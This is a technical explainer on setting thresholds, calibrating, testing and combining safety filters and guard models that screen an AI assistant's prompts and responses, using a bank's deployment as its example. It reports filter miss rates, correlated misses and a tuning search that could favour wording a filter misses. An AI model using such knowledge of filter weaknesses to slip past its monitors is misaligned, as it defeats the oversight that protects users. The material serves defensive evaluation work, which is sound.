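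This is the conformal method that Sinha used for unsupported answers, and it controls the error rate only on average. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing about any one calibration set, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks a ranked score as the threshold so that the error rate stays within the limit with high probability. For 95% confidence, the bank could allow only four false alarms in the sample.

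| Flag only scores above the | False alarms in the sample | Average rate on new responses | Chance that the true rate is over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh highest | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Tenth highest | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Fifth highest | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution. When the threshold is the fifth highest score, the true rate is over 1% only if fewer than five of the 1,000 sampled scores fall in the top 1% of all acceptable scores.

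The stricter rule raises the threshold, so it catches fewer violations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests using this kind of control when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough labelled examples. For the bank, this is a better reason to apply it to misses than to false alarms.

To choose a threshold that meets its budget for misses, the bank sorts its violating responses by score and counts up from the lowest. This budget may conflict with the one for false alarms. When Kadadekar set the centroid filters for a miss rate of 5%, they flagged at least 71% of acceptable responses. If no threshold meets both budgets, the bank needs a better filter or a looser budget. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for image classifiers, returns "not certified" when this happens instead of the least bad threshold.

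A filter with few possible scores, such as an equally weighted vote among five neighbours, may have no threshold that meets the budget exactly.

### How many responses a test needs

After fixing the threshold, the bank runs the filter once on the test data. Suppose it flags none of 3,000 acceptable responses. If the true false positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of flagging none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5.0%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, if the filter flags none of n acceptable responses, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3 ÷ n.

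The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 0.16% with one false alarm in 3,000 to 0.56% with ten. These limits come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which *ShiftGuard* also uses. Recall is usually much less certain, because violating responses are scarce. If the filter misses five of 100 violating responses, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the upper limit is 10.2%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 3,000 responses answer only 300 prompts, ten each, and the correlation between errors on the same prompt is 0.5. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of 545 independent responses. Observing zero errors then supports an error rate below about 0.55%. Labeling one response to each of 3,000 prompts is better.

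Testing many filters or thresholds on the same data also makes the result less reliable, because the best one may have scored well by chance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 20 filters and 95% overall confidence, each filter's limit must hold with 99.75% confidence. Showing that a filter's false alarm rate is below 0.1% would then take about 6,000 acceptable responses with no false alarms.

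### Automatic tuning

A program can search for the best settings for both the system prompt and the threshold. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) combined four optional safety instructions with three filter modes to give 48 settings for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One mode had no filter, "mild" replaced responses with a risk score of at least 0.5, and "strict" replaced those with a score of at least 0.8. "Strict" therefore blocks fewer responses than "mild", despite its name.

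Testing every setting on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts took 7,200 responses. Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next, ran 24 trials, each with ten prompts of each kind. Abdulkadir then retested the best five settings on all 150 prompts. This shorter search took 1,470 responses, about a fifth as many, and its best setting performed about as well as the best from the full search.

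With ten prompts of each kind, one response changes a rate by 10 percentage points, so the search could easily select the wrong setting. The reported performance also comes from the same prompts used to choose the settings.

Using the same classifier to filter the responses and judge the results was another problem. The mild filter replaced every response that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, yet with no added instructions the classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreaks as successful. The prompts probably affected its scores, causing it to flag the refusals too. An operator who tunes settings automatically needs human labels or a different judge, and test data that wasn't used for tuning.

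### When a score of 0.8 means 80%

A filter is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequency of violations, so that 80% of the responses with a score of 0.8 are violations. Calibration matters less if the operator only compares scores with a threshold chosen as above. It matters more if staff read the score as a probability or if a program weighs it against the harm an error would cause.

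The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a violation and the outcome, which is 1 for a violating response and 0 for an acceptable one. Lower is better. Suppose two filters give the same verdicts on ten responses and get two of them wrong. The first always gives its verdict a probability of 0.80, and the second 0.99. Their Brier scores are

(8 × 0.20² + 2 × 0.80²) ÷ 10 = 0.160 and (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) ÷ 10 = 0.196.

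The two filters have the same F1, but the second is overconfident. The Brier score also depends on how well a filter separates the two kinds of response, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration more directly, by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its verdicts that are correct.

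In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared calibration across guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a response and computes how well it can predict them, first with the label "unsafe" and then with "safe". It calculates a risk score from this comparison instead of predicting a verdict directly. If the response is four times as probable under "unsafe", the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

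The team tested the models on three sets of labelled prompts and three of labelled responses, and added a set of harmless prompts for the calibration measures. The last two columns are averages over the response sets only.

| Model | F1, all sets | Brier, all sets | ECE, all sets | F1, responses | ECE, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 84.9 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 89.3 | 0.070 |
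| WildGuard (7B) | 84.8 | 0.104 | 0.109 | 90.4 | 0.069 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 83.2 | 0.104 | 0.126 | 86.1 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 82.8 | 0.113 | 0.138 | 89.5 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 82.3 | 0.108 | 0.118 | 87.6 | 0.065 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.1 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 82.2 | 0.122 |

LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard have almost the same F1 across all the sets, but LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated. This advantage disappears on responses alone, where Granite Guardian has the lowest ECE, so the evidence for LLaDA-Guard's calibration comes mainly from prompts.

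Lek and colleagues also ran a test that any operator can copy. They attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs, and had each model classify the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate templates for prompts and responses.

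A filter calibrated on a test set will be miscalibrated on traffic with a different share of violations. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that violating and acceptable responses are equally common, so a score of 0.8 means 4 to 1 odds of a violation only when that is true. At the bank, where one response in 1,000 is a violation, the same score means odds of 4 to 999, or a chance of about 0.4%.

### Correcting overconfident scores

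Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence. The program divides every raw score by one number, T, before converting it to a probability. A raw score of 4 normally becomes 0.98, but with T = 4 it becomes 0.73. A raw score of 0 still becomes 0.5 and the ranking of responses doesn't change, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose language models used as moderators. All six were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and temperature scaling reduced their expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The tests used about 200 items from each of seven English datasets, mostly prompts or short statements.

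A model with a low ECE can still be a poor filter. Before scaling, OLMo-2 had almost the lowest ECE of the six models, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Llama 3.1 missed only 8% but wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Temperature scaling can't correct either problem.

Fitting a temperature requires labelled data, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that operators may have none for responses from an unfamiliar model. The bank can fit the temperature on its validation responses.

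### Calibrating cosine similarity

A cosine similarity of 0.8 can mean different things with different encoders, and it isn't a probability of 80%. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared the similarities from six encoders with people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how similar two sentences are. For pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was between 0.70 and 0.76 with three of the encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but between 0.19 and 0.21 with e5-base and gte-base.

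The remedy is to fit an increasing function that converts cosines to the human scale. The simplest is Platt scaling:

calibrated score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the cosine similarity and a and b are numbers fitted to the labelled pairs. Before calibration, between 29% and 73% of the pairs with a score of at least 0.8 were truly similar, depending on the encoder. Afterwards, the range was 80% to 85%.

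The bank should fit a and b to responses labelled as violating or acceptable, because a response can resemble a forbidden example without being a violation. Suppose it fits a = 20 and b = −15 on a sample with equal numbers of each. A similarity of 0.80 then gives a probability of 0.73, and 0.70 gives 0.27. If the odds of a violation in live traffic are 1 to 999, the bank adds ln(1 ÷ 999), or −6.9, to b, and the probability at 0.80 falls to about 0.3%.

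A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits a series of rising steps instead of a curve. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) warns that it can overfit small samples and recommends Platt scaling when data are scarce, because that method has only two parameters.

Calibration never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't correct the errors that negation causes. The fitted function also depends on the data used to fit it. When Tacheny applied the functions to two datasets with different rating instructions, the calibrated scores no longer matched the human ratings. The bank should refit the function after changing the encoder or the reference set.

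### Disputed labels and familiar test data

Wrong labels matter most when the allowed error rate is low. Suppose six of the bank's 3,000 "acceptable" test responses are actually violations and the filter correctly flags them. The measured false positive rate is then 0.2%, even if the filter made no false alarms. The bank should have a third person review every apparent false alarm and a random sample of the other responses, because reviewing only the apparent errors can correct labels only in the filter's favour.

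Even careful labellers will sometimes disagree because the policy is unclear. If the two labellers often disagree about whether an answer "recommends" a fund, the bank should clarify that rule and label those answers again rather than drop them. Leaving out unclear cases can make a test too easy. *Safety-Flag*, for example, leaves out statements with a middling toxicity rating from one collection, which makes that part of the test easier than real moderation.

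Results also look too good when a guard model was trained on the test data or on similar examples. WildGuard and Aegis were both trained on data that overlaps with the test sets of the same names, so Hu reports those results separately. Developers of other guard models don't always publish their training data. Testing on responses that the bank's own assistant generated after the guard model's release avoids the problem.

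### Testing each language

An average over all traffic can hide a failure in one language. If 5% of the bank's customers write in French, a random sample of 3,000 acceptable responses contains about 150 in French. Even if the filter flags none of those 150, the result supports only the claim that the false-alarm rate in French is below 2.0%. The bank needs a larger French sample and perhaps a separate threshold for French.

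Translating a policy doesn't ensure that a filter applies it equally across languages. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a project at Mozilla.ai that began with 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum. Native speakers rated models' responses in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto, and the team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into written policies in English and Farsi. The guardrails scored responses differently under the English and Farsi versions of the same policy.

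They also often approved claims that they had no means of checking, such as whether a charity exists. No threshold can fix that.

### After a model or policy update

The guarantees described above depend on new responses resembling the ones used to set the threshold. A new version of the assistant can break this condition by writing longer answers or adding more warnings, even if the filter hasn't changed. Before switching, the bank can send the same few thousand prompts to both versions, compare the filter's scores and label a sample of the new responses.

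Between updates, the bank can monitor the number of flags for early signs of a problem. If the filter normally flags 1% of 10,000 responses a day, the bank should expect about 100 flags, and between 80 and 120 on most days. A day with 150 needs an explanation, though the bank can tell whether violations or false alarms have increased only by labelling responses. A steady number doesn't prove that the filter still works, because the filter may miss a new kind of violation.

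When the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong. The bank has to relabel the responses that the new rule affects and choose the threshold again. The old test set is still useful for detecting unexpected changes, but once the bank has used it to adjust the filter, the bank needs new test data for an unbiased result.

### Predicting when a verdict is wrong

Privacy rules sometimes stop staff from reading live conversations, so they can't label new samples. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate a guardrail's errors without human readers. They used public datasets with known labels to train a second model, which receives a text and the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right.

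The Microsoft team used 13 datasets of inputs, mostly harmful requests and attacks, so the results are not direct evidence about responses. They held out each dataset in turn and trained or prompted the second model with the others. The table shows how often each guardrail's verdicts were correct on the held-out datasets, and how often the predictions from two kinds of second model were correct. One is GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten examples (the best of three versions), and the other is a small neural network that uses the text's embedding.

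| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | GPT-5.4's predictions | Embedding network's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 58% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% | 70% |

Predicting that a yes-or-no verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. An operator who reversed every verdict that GPT-5.4 predicted to be wrong would therefore get a filter with the accuracy shown in the third column. The gains show mainly that GPT-5.4 classified these texts better than the guardrails did, at a higher cost.

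The second model may be more useful for ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be right. Faulkner and colleagues tested this with the embedding network and several fine-tuned models, but not with GPT-5.4, which returned no probabilities. The best rankings let an operator accept 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, while the error rate over all verdicts was 33% to 44%. On average, the embedding network ranked verdicts almost as well as the best fine-tuned model, but it was weaker on gpt-oss-safeguard.

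The team took those acceptance rates from the test results, so an operator can't expect the same error rate on new traffic. The probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of at least 0.206. Averaging them would give a misleading estimate of the filter's accuracy, so the bank still needs some labelled responses that staff are allowed to read.

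## Combining filters and acting on a flag

If an operator can tell which results are doubtful from a filter that uses little compute, they can send only those cases to a stronger filter. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and Anthropic's probe and classifier form one. When a filter flags a response, the operator has to decide what to send the customer instead.

### The delay and recall of a cascade

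Suppose the bank puts a small classifier that takes 5 milliseconds in front of a guard model that takes 250. The classifier clears 95% of responses and sends the other 5% to the guard model, which decides whether to block them. The mean delay is

5 + 0.05 × 250 = 17.5 milliseconds.

No single customer waits 17.5 milliseconds, because 95% of responses take 5 milliseconds and the rest take 255. In general, a cascade is faster on average than the strong filter alone only if

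cheap filter's time < (1 − share sent on) × strong filter's time.

Suppose the classifier passes 98% of violating responses to the guard model, which flags 95% of them. If the two filters' misses are independent, the cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, which is lower than either filter's recall alone. The classifier needs a low threshold because the guard model never receives the violations that the classifier clears.

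The filters' misses are rarely independent. Out of 1,000 violating responses, the classifier clears 20, and the guard model would miss 50 if it saw all of them. If the misses are independent, the two filters both miss one response, so the cascade misses 20 + 50 − 1 = 69, for a recall of 93.1%. If all 20 are among the 50, the cascade misses only 50, for a recall of 95%. Correlated misses help a cascade slightly because more of the violations the classifier clears are ones the guard model would have missed anyway.

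The bank could instead run both filters on every response and block any response that either one flags. A violation then gets through only if both filters miss it, so recall is lower when the filters tend to miss the same violations. The table compares the two rules, assuming the classifier flags 5% of acceptable responses and the guard model flags 1%. The ranges cover every possible overlap between the filters' errors.

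| Rule | Recall if misses are independent | Possible recall | False positive rate if errors are independent | Possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if both flag (cascade) | 93.1% | 93–95% | 0.05% | 0–1% |
| Block if either flags | 99.9% | 98–100% | 5.95% | 5–6% |

If the two filters' errors are independent, the cascade would raise about 500 false alarms on the million responses in the earlier example, compared with 9,990 for the guard model alone. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 8.7% to 65%. These figures are optimistic because both filters are likely to flag the same acceptable responses, such as a warning against a fund. If the classifier forwarded every response that the guard model wrongly flags, the cascade would raise all 9,990 false alarms.

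### COGNIT-Guard

A cascade can also be slower than its strong filter. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade that screens prompts, not responses. The paper's main test set consists of Chinese questions about law and compliance, and the harmless ones often contain alarming terms. The weaker filter uses word frequencies and decision trees, and runs on an ordinary processor. Unlike the bank's classifier, it can block a prompt as well as clear it. Its verdict stands if it gives that verdict a probability at or above the threshold. Otherwise, a 322-million-parameter encoder running on a Huawei AI chip decides.

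Chen tried several thresholds on 635 prompts. The estimated delays leave out the first filter's time for prompts that go on to the encoder, so the last column includes it.

| Threshold | Prompts sent to the encoder | Accuracy | False positive rate | Chen's estimated mean delay | Corrected mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 100% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 21.8 ms | 21.8 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.6% | 0% | 17.4 ms | 23.8 ms |
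| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.6% | 0% | 14.3 ms | 17.8 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.3% | 2.5% | 11.5 ms | 12.3 ms |
| Cheap filter alone | 0% | 97.2% | 2.5% | 10.5 ms | 10.5 ms |

A threshold of 0.80 still looks good after the correction, but these delays leave out the time needed to compute the word frequencies. In a live test, the first filter took 38.9 milliseconds because it also had to process the text. The encoder takes only 21.8 milliseconds, so no threshold could make the cascade faster than the encoder alone. The cascade's mean delay was 41.6 milliseconds. Prompts that reached the encoder took 89.5 milliseconds, including 28.8 to pass them between the two programs. The cascade did reduce the load on the AI chip, which processed only 7 of the 130 prompts.

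The live cascade judged 129 of the 130 prompts correctly and flagged none of the 48 harmless ones. With so few harmless prompts, the true false positive rate could be as high as 6%. The absence of false positives may be luck, because the live test used a threshold of 0.70, which wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless prompts in the larger test. The encoder is also specialized. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, it was right 57% of the time, and 65% after Chen added general examples to its training.

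### Filtering prompts, responses or both

A prompt filter and a response filter together apply the "either" rule, since each can block the exchange. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt filter, a response filter, both filters together, and a response filter with flagged responses rewritten. The comparison is based on what the user finally sees. Usefulness is the share of prompts for which the user sees a harmless, relevant response, and harmful exposure is the share for which the user sees a harmful one.

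The team, from Microsoft and Goodfire, ran two tests. For the product test, annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, about half of them harmful. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, Microsoft's Azure service filtered them, and people labelled the results. The public test used 5,654 real chatbot prompts from the ToxicChat collection. GPT-5 answered them, a small open filter did the filtering, and language models did the labelling. All figures in the table are shares of all prompts, and "harmless blocked" counts harmless prompts that ended in a block.

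| Set-up | Usefulness, product | Harmful exposure, product | Harmless blocked, product | Usefulness, public | Harmful exposure, public | Harmless blocked, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% | 0% | 95.8% | 1.33% | 0% |
| Prompt filter | 47.8% | 1.28% | 3.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% | 1.95% |
| Response filter | 85.7% | 2.40% | 2.08% | 92.6% | 0.62% | 1.43% |
| Both filters | 45.8% | 0.96% | 5.20% | 83.2% | 0.19% | 3.01% |
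| Response filter with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.40% | 0% | 96.0% | 0.62% | 0.27% |

The response filter kept far more useful responses than the prompt filter, probably because the models already handle most harmful prompts safely. In the product test, 581 of the 618 harmful prompts received a harmless response, and a prompt filter blocks those exchanges unnecessarily.

The usefulness scores exaggerate what users lose, because a refusal counts as useful if it refers to the request, while a fixed block message doesn't. When the prompt filter blocks a harmful prompt, the user often loses only a better-worded refusal. The two filters are much closer in the number of harmless prompts they blocked in the product test, at 41 for the prompt filter and 26 for the response filter.

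The response filter was also inaccurate. It caught 16 of the 46 harmful responses in the product test and blocked 104 harmless ones, so only 13% of its flags were correct. The prompt filter prevented 30 of the 46, but it blocked half of all prompts.

Adding a prompt filter to the response filter reduced harmful exposure in both tests, but by less than it would have if the two filters' errors had been independent. In the public test, 16 of the 75 harmful responses got past the prompt filter and 35 got past the response filter. If the errors had been independent, 7 or 8 would have got past both, but 11 did.

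Hu and colleagues advise operators to set a limit on harmful exposure and then choose the most useful set-up that meets it. In the product test, the response filter is the best of the three blocking set-ups if the limit is 2.40% or higher. The prompt filter is best for a limit between 1.28% and 2.40%, and using both filters is best between 0.96% and 1.28%. None of the three meets a limit below 0.96%. These percentages would be different on ordinary traffic, where harm is much rarer.

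The team also replayed 150,454 real prompts from two days of traffic. Using only the response filter instead of both filters reduced the number of harmless prompts blocked from about 178 to 140 and raised the number of harmful responses shown from about 118 to 120. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations, so these counts rely on an automatic grader, and a difference of two could easily be a grading error.

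Both tests used the same filter for prompts and responses, although the filters were designed mainly for short, prompt-like text. A filter trained on responses might be better at checking them. The results also cover only single exchanges in a chat. An agent may already have sent a payment by the time a filter checks its response, so the operator has to check the action before the agent carries it out.

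### What to do with a flagged response

The bank can respond to different flags in different ways. For example, it could mask another customer's account number but rewrite an answer that recommends a fund.

| Action | Suitable for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a fixed message | Responses with nothing worth keeping | After a false alarm, the customer gets no answer |
| Mask part of the text | Account numbers and other short strings | The rest of the text may still reveal the secret or do harm |
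| Rewrite | Mostly acceptable answers with a few bad passages | The rewrite may lose useful details and needs its own check |
| Generate again | Violations that appear in only some of the model's attempts | A difficult question can produce the same violation each time |
| Send to a person | Rare, costly decisions that can wait | Slow and expensive |
| Hand to another model | Harm that requires a very capable model | Customers with harmless requests get a weaker answer |

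Refusing is the only one of these actions that needs no further processing. The refusal message should suggest a next step, such as calling an adviser at a given number, because many customers who see it will have asked something innocent.

### Rewriting

In Hu and colleagues' system, a flagged response first goes to a router, which decides whether to rewrite it or replace it with a refusal that refers to the request and suggests a safe alternative. The router also identifies the subject so the program can choose suitable instructions. A language model with 4 billion parameters then writes the new text, and the same filter checks it once. If the filter flags it again, the user gets the fixed block message.

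In the product test, the router assigned 37 of the 120 flagged responses to rewriting and 83 to refusal. The filter passed 117 of the new texts, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.7% to 95.0%. Most of this gain comes from correcting the filter's false alarms, since 104 of the 120 flagged responses were harmless and relevant. Rewriting would add less with a more precise filter.

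Rewriting didn't change the number of harmful responses that users saw, because the filter had missed all 30 of them. The same filter checks the rewritten text, so it may miss the same kinds of harm there. In the public version, an automatic search wrote the instructions for the rewriting model. It tried to maximise a score weighted 0.6 for passing the filter, 0.3 for relevance and 0.1 for a separate judgement of harmlessness. The search could favour wording that the filter misses, although the grader found no harm in the 202 new texts that users would have seen. The operator also has to repeat the search after changing the filter.

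The usefulness score does not capture some losses. In one case, the assistant answered a prejudiced claim about Hindus with a detailed rebuttal. The filter flagged the rebuttal, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited the policy. Both versions count as useful. In the public test, a judge model classified 31 of the 146 supposed rewrites as refusals. When the team removed the router and had the model rewrite everything, the judge classified 106 of 230 as refusals, yet usefulness was slightly higher than with the router.

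A review of 109 examples also found that some answers about self-harm no longer included details of crisis services. At the bank, a rewrite could drop a charge or a deadline, so the bank should run a grounding check on the new text and compare it with the original to find any missing warnings.

The choice of router had a large effect on delay. Routing and rewriting took an average of 0.47 seconds per flagged response with probes as routers, and 13.8 seconds with a language model making both routing decisions. Every version that used GPT-5 to write the new text took more than 17 seconds. Usefulness was between 94.1% and 95.0% for all eleven versions in the product test, so the slower ones had no clear advantage.

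The system rewrote 9.6% of responses, which adds an average of about 0.045 seconds per response, calculated the same way as for a cascade. A customer whose answer is flagged waits much longer, because these times exclude generating the original answer and running both filter checks. The system also has to hold back the original text, so it can't use ordinary streaming.

### Generating again

A simpler remedy is to ask the original model for another answer. In *KoSBI*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this method to reduce social bias in Korean text. They collected 34,214 pairs of a context and a following sentence, covering 72 social groups, and trained a classifier to recognise biased sentences. Each language model then wrote eight candidate sentences in advance for a context, and the classifier chose the safest.

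In a human evaluation of three models, the share of unsafe sentences fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. This is a large improvement for a weak classifier (macro-F1 of 71.2), but choosing among candidates only requires ranking them roughly in the right order. Text quality showed no consistent change. The share of sentences that passed every quality check rose from 49% to 54% for one model, fell from 62% to 57% for another and hardly changed for GPT-3.

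Generating eight candidate sentences and choosing the safest helps less than it would if the candidates were independent. With the largest of the Korean models, the classifier accepted a single sentence in 64.7% of cases. If the candidates were independent, at least one of eight would be acceptable in more than 99.9% of cases, but the actual figure was 88.7%. Some contexts, especially those that already expressed a prejudice, led to unsafe sentences almost every time. The method also requires generating eight times as much text. Because the safest candidate may still be a violation, the operator needs a threshold as well.

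An operator can save most of that computation by generating again only after a flag. But each new attempt is another chance for the filter to miss a violation. Suppose half of the assistant's answers to a certain question recommend a fund, and the filter flags 95% of those and 1% of the acceptable answers. If the bank blocks flagged answers, the customer sees a recommendation in 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% of cases. The filter flags 48% of first attempts, so with one retry the figure is

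2.5% + 0.48 × 2.5% = 3.7%.

With unlimited retries it reaches 4.8%. Retrying also gets the customer an acceptable answer more often, so one retry may be worth the added risk. Adding an instruction for the second attempt, such as "compare types of account and don't recommend a product", would be better than sampling again from the same prompt.

### Sending the case to a person

Human review works best when the volume is low and the customer can wait. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, the 10,940 flags from the guard model alone would take about 365 hours. The cascade's roughly 1,430 flags, a figure that assumes independent errors, would take about 48 hours, which is still longer than most customers would wait in a chat.

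Human review is more practical for an agent's actions than for its text. OpenAI advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and to block the action if no reviewer is available. The bank could apply this to a transfer or an account closure, where an hour's delay does less harm than a mistake.

### Handing the request to another model

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now document this option. Anthropic's automatic switch from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model also covers Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, flagged requests about biology and chemistry now go to Opus 5, while those about cyberattack techniques still go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. They also check the model's outputs, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable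 5's biology safeguards*.

Switching to a less capable model can limit the help available to someone who wants to cause harm, while a legitimate user still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and accepts it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

Users can turn off automatic model switching for Opus 5 and 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model. Developers can similarly choose what happens to a blocked request. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes a setting that makes the service retry the request on Opus 4.8 and mark the result to show which model answered. Without that setting, the application receives a refusal and a category that identifies the classifier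 responsible.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which classifiers send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less skilled in computer security. For some requests to GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead tells users that extra safety checks will take time and lets them retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

Switching models would not solve the bank's main problem. Recommending a fund takes no special ability, so a weaker model could also do it, and might follow the bank's instructions less reliably. The bank could use a second model with narrower instructions, or one that can only quote approved answers, but it should apply the same filter to that model's output.
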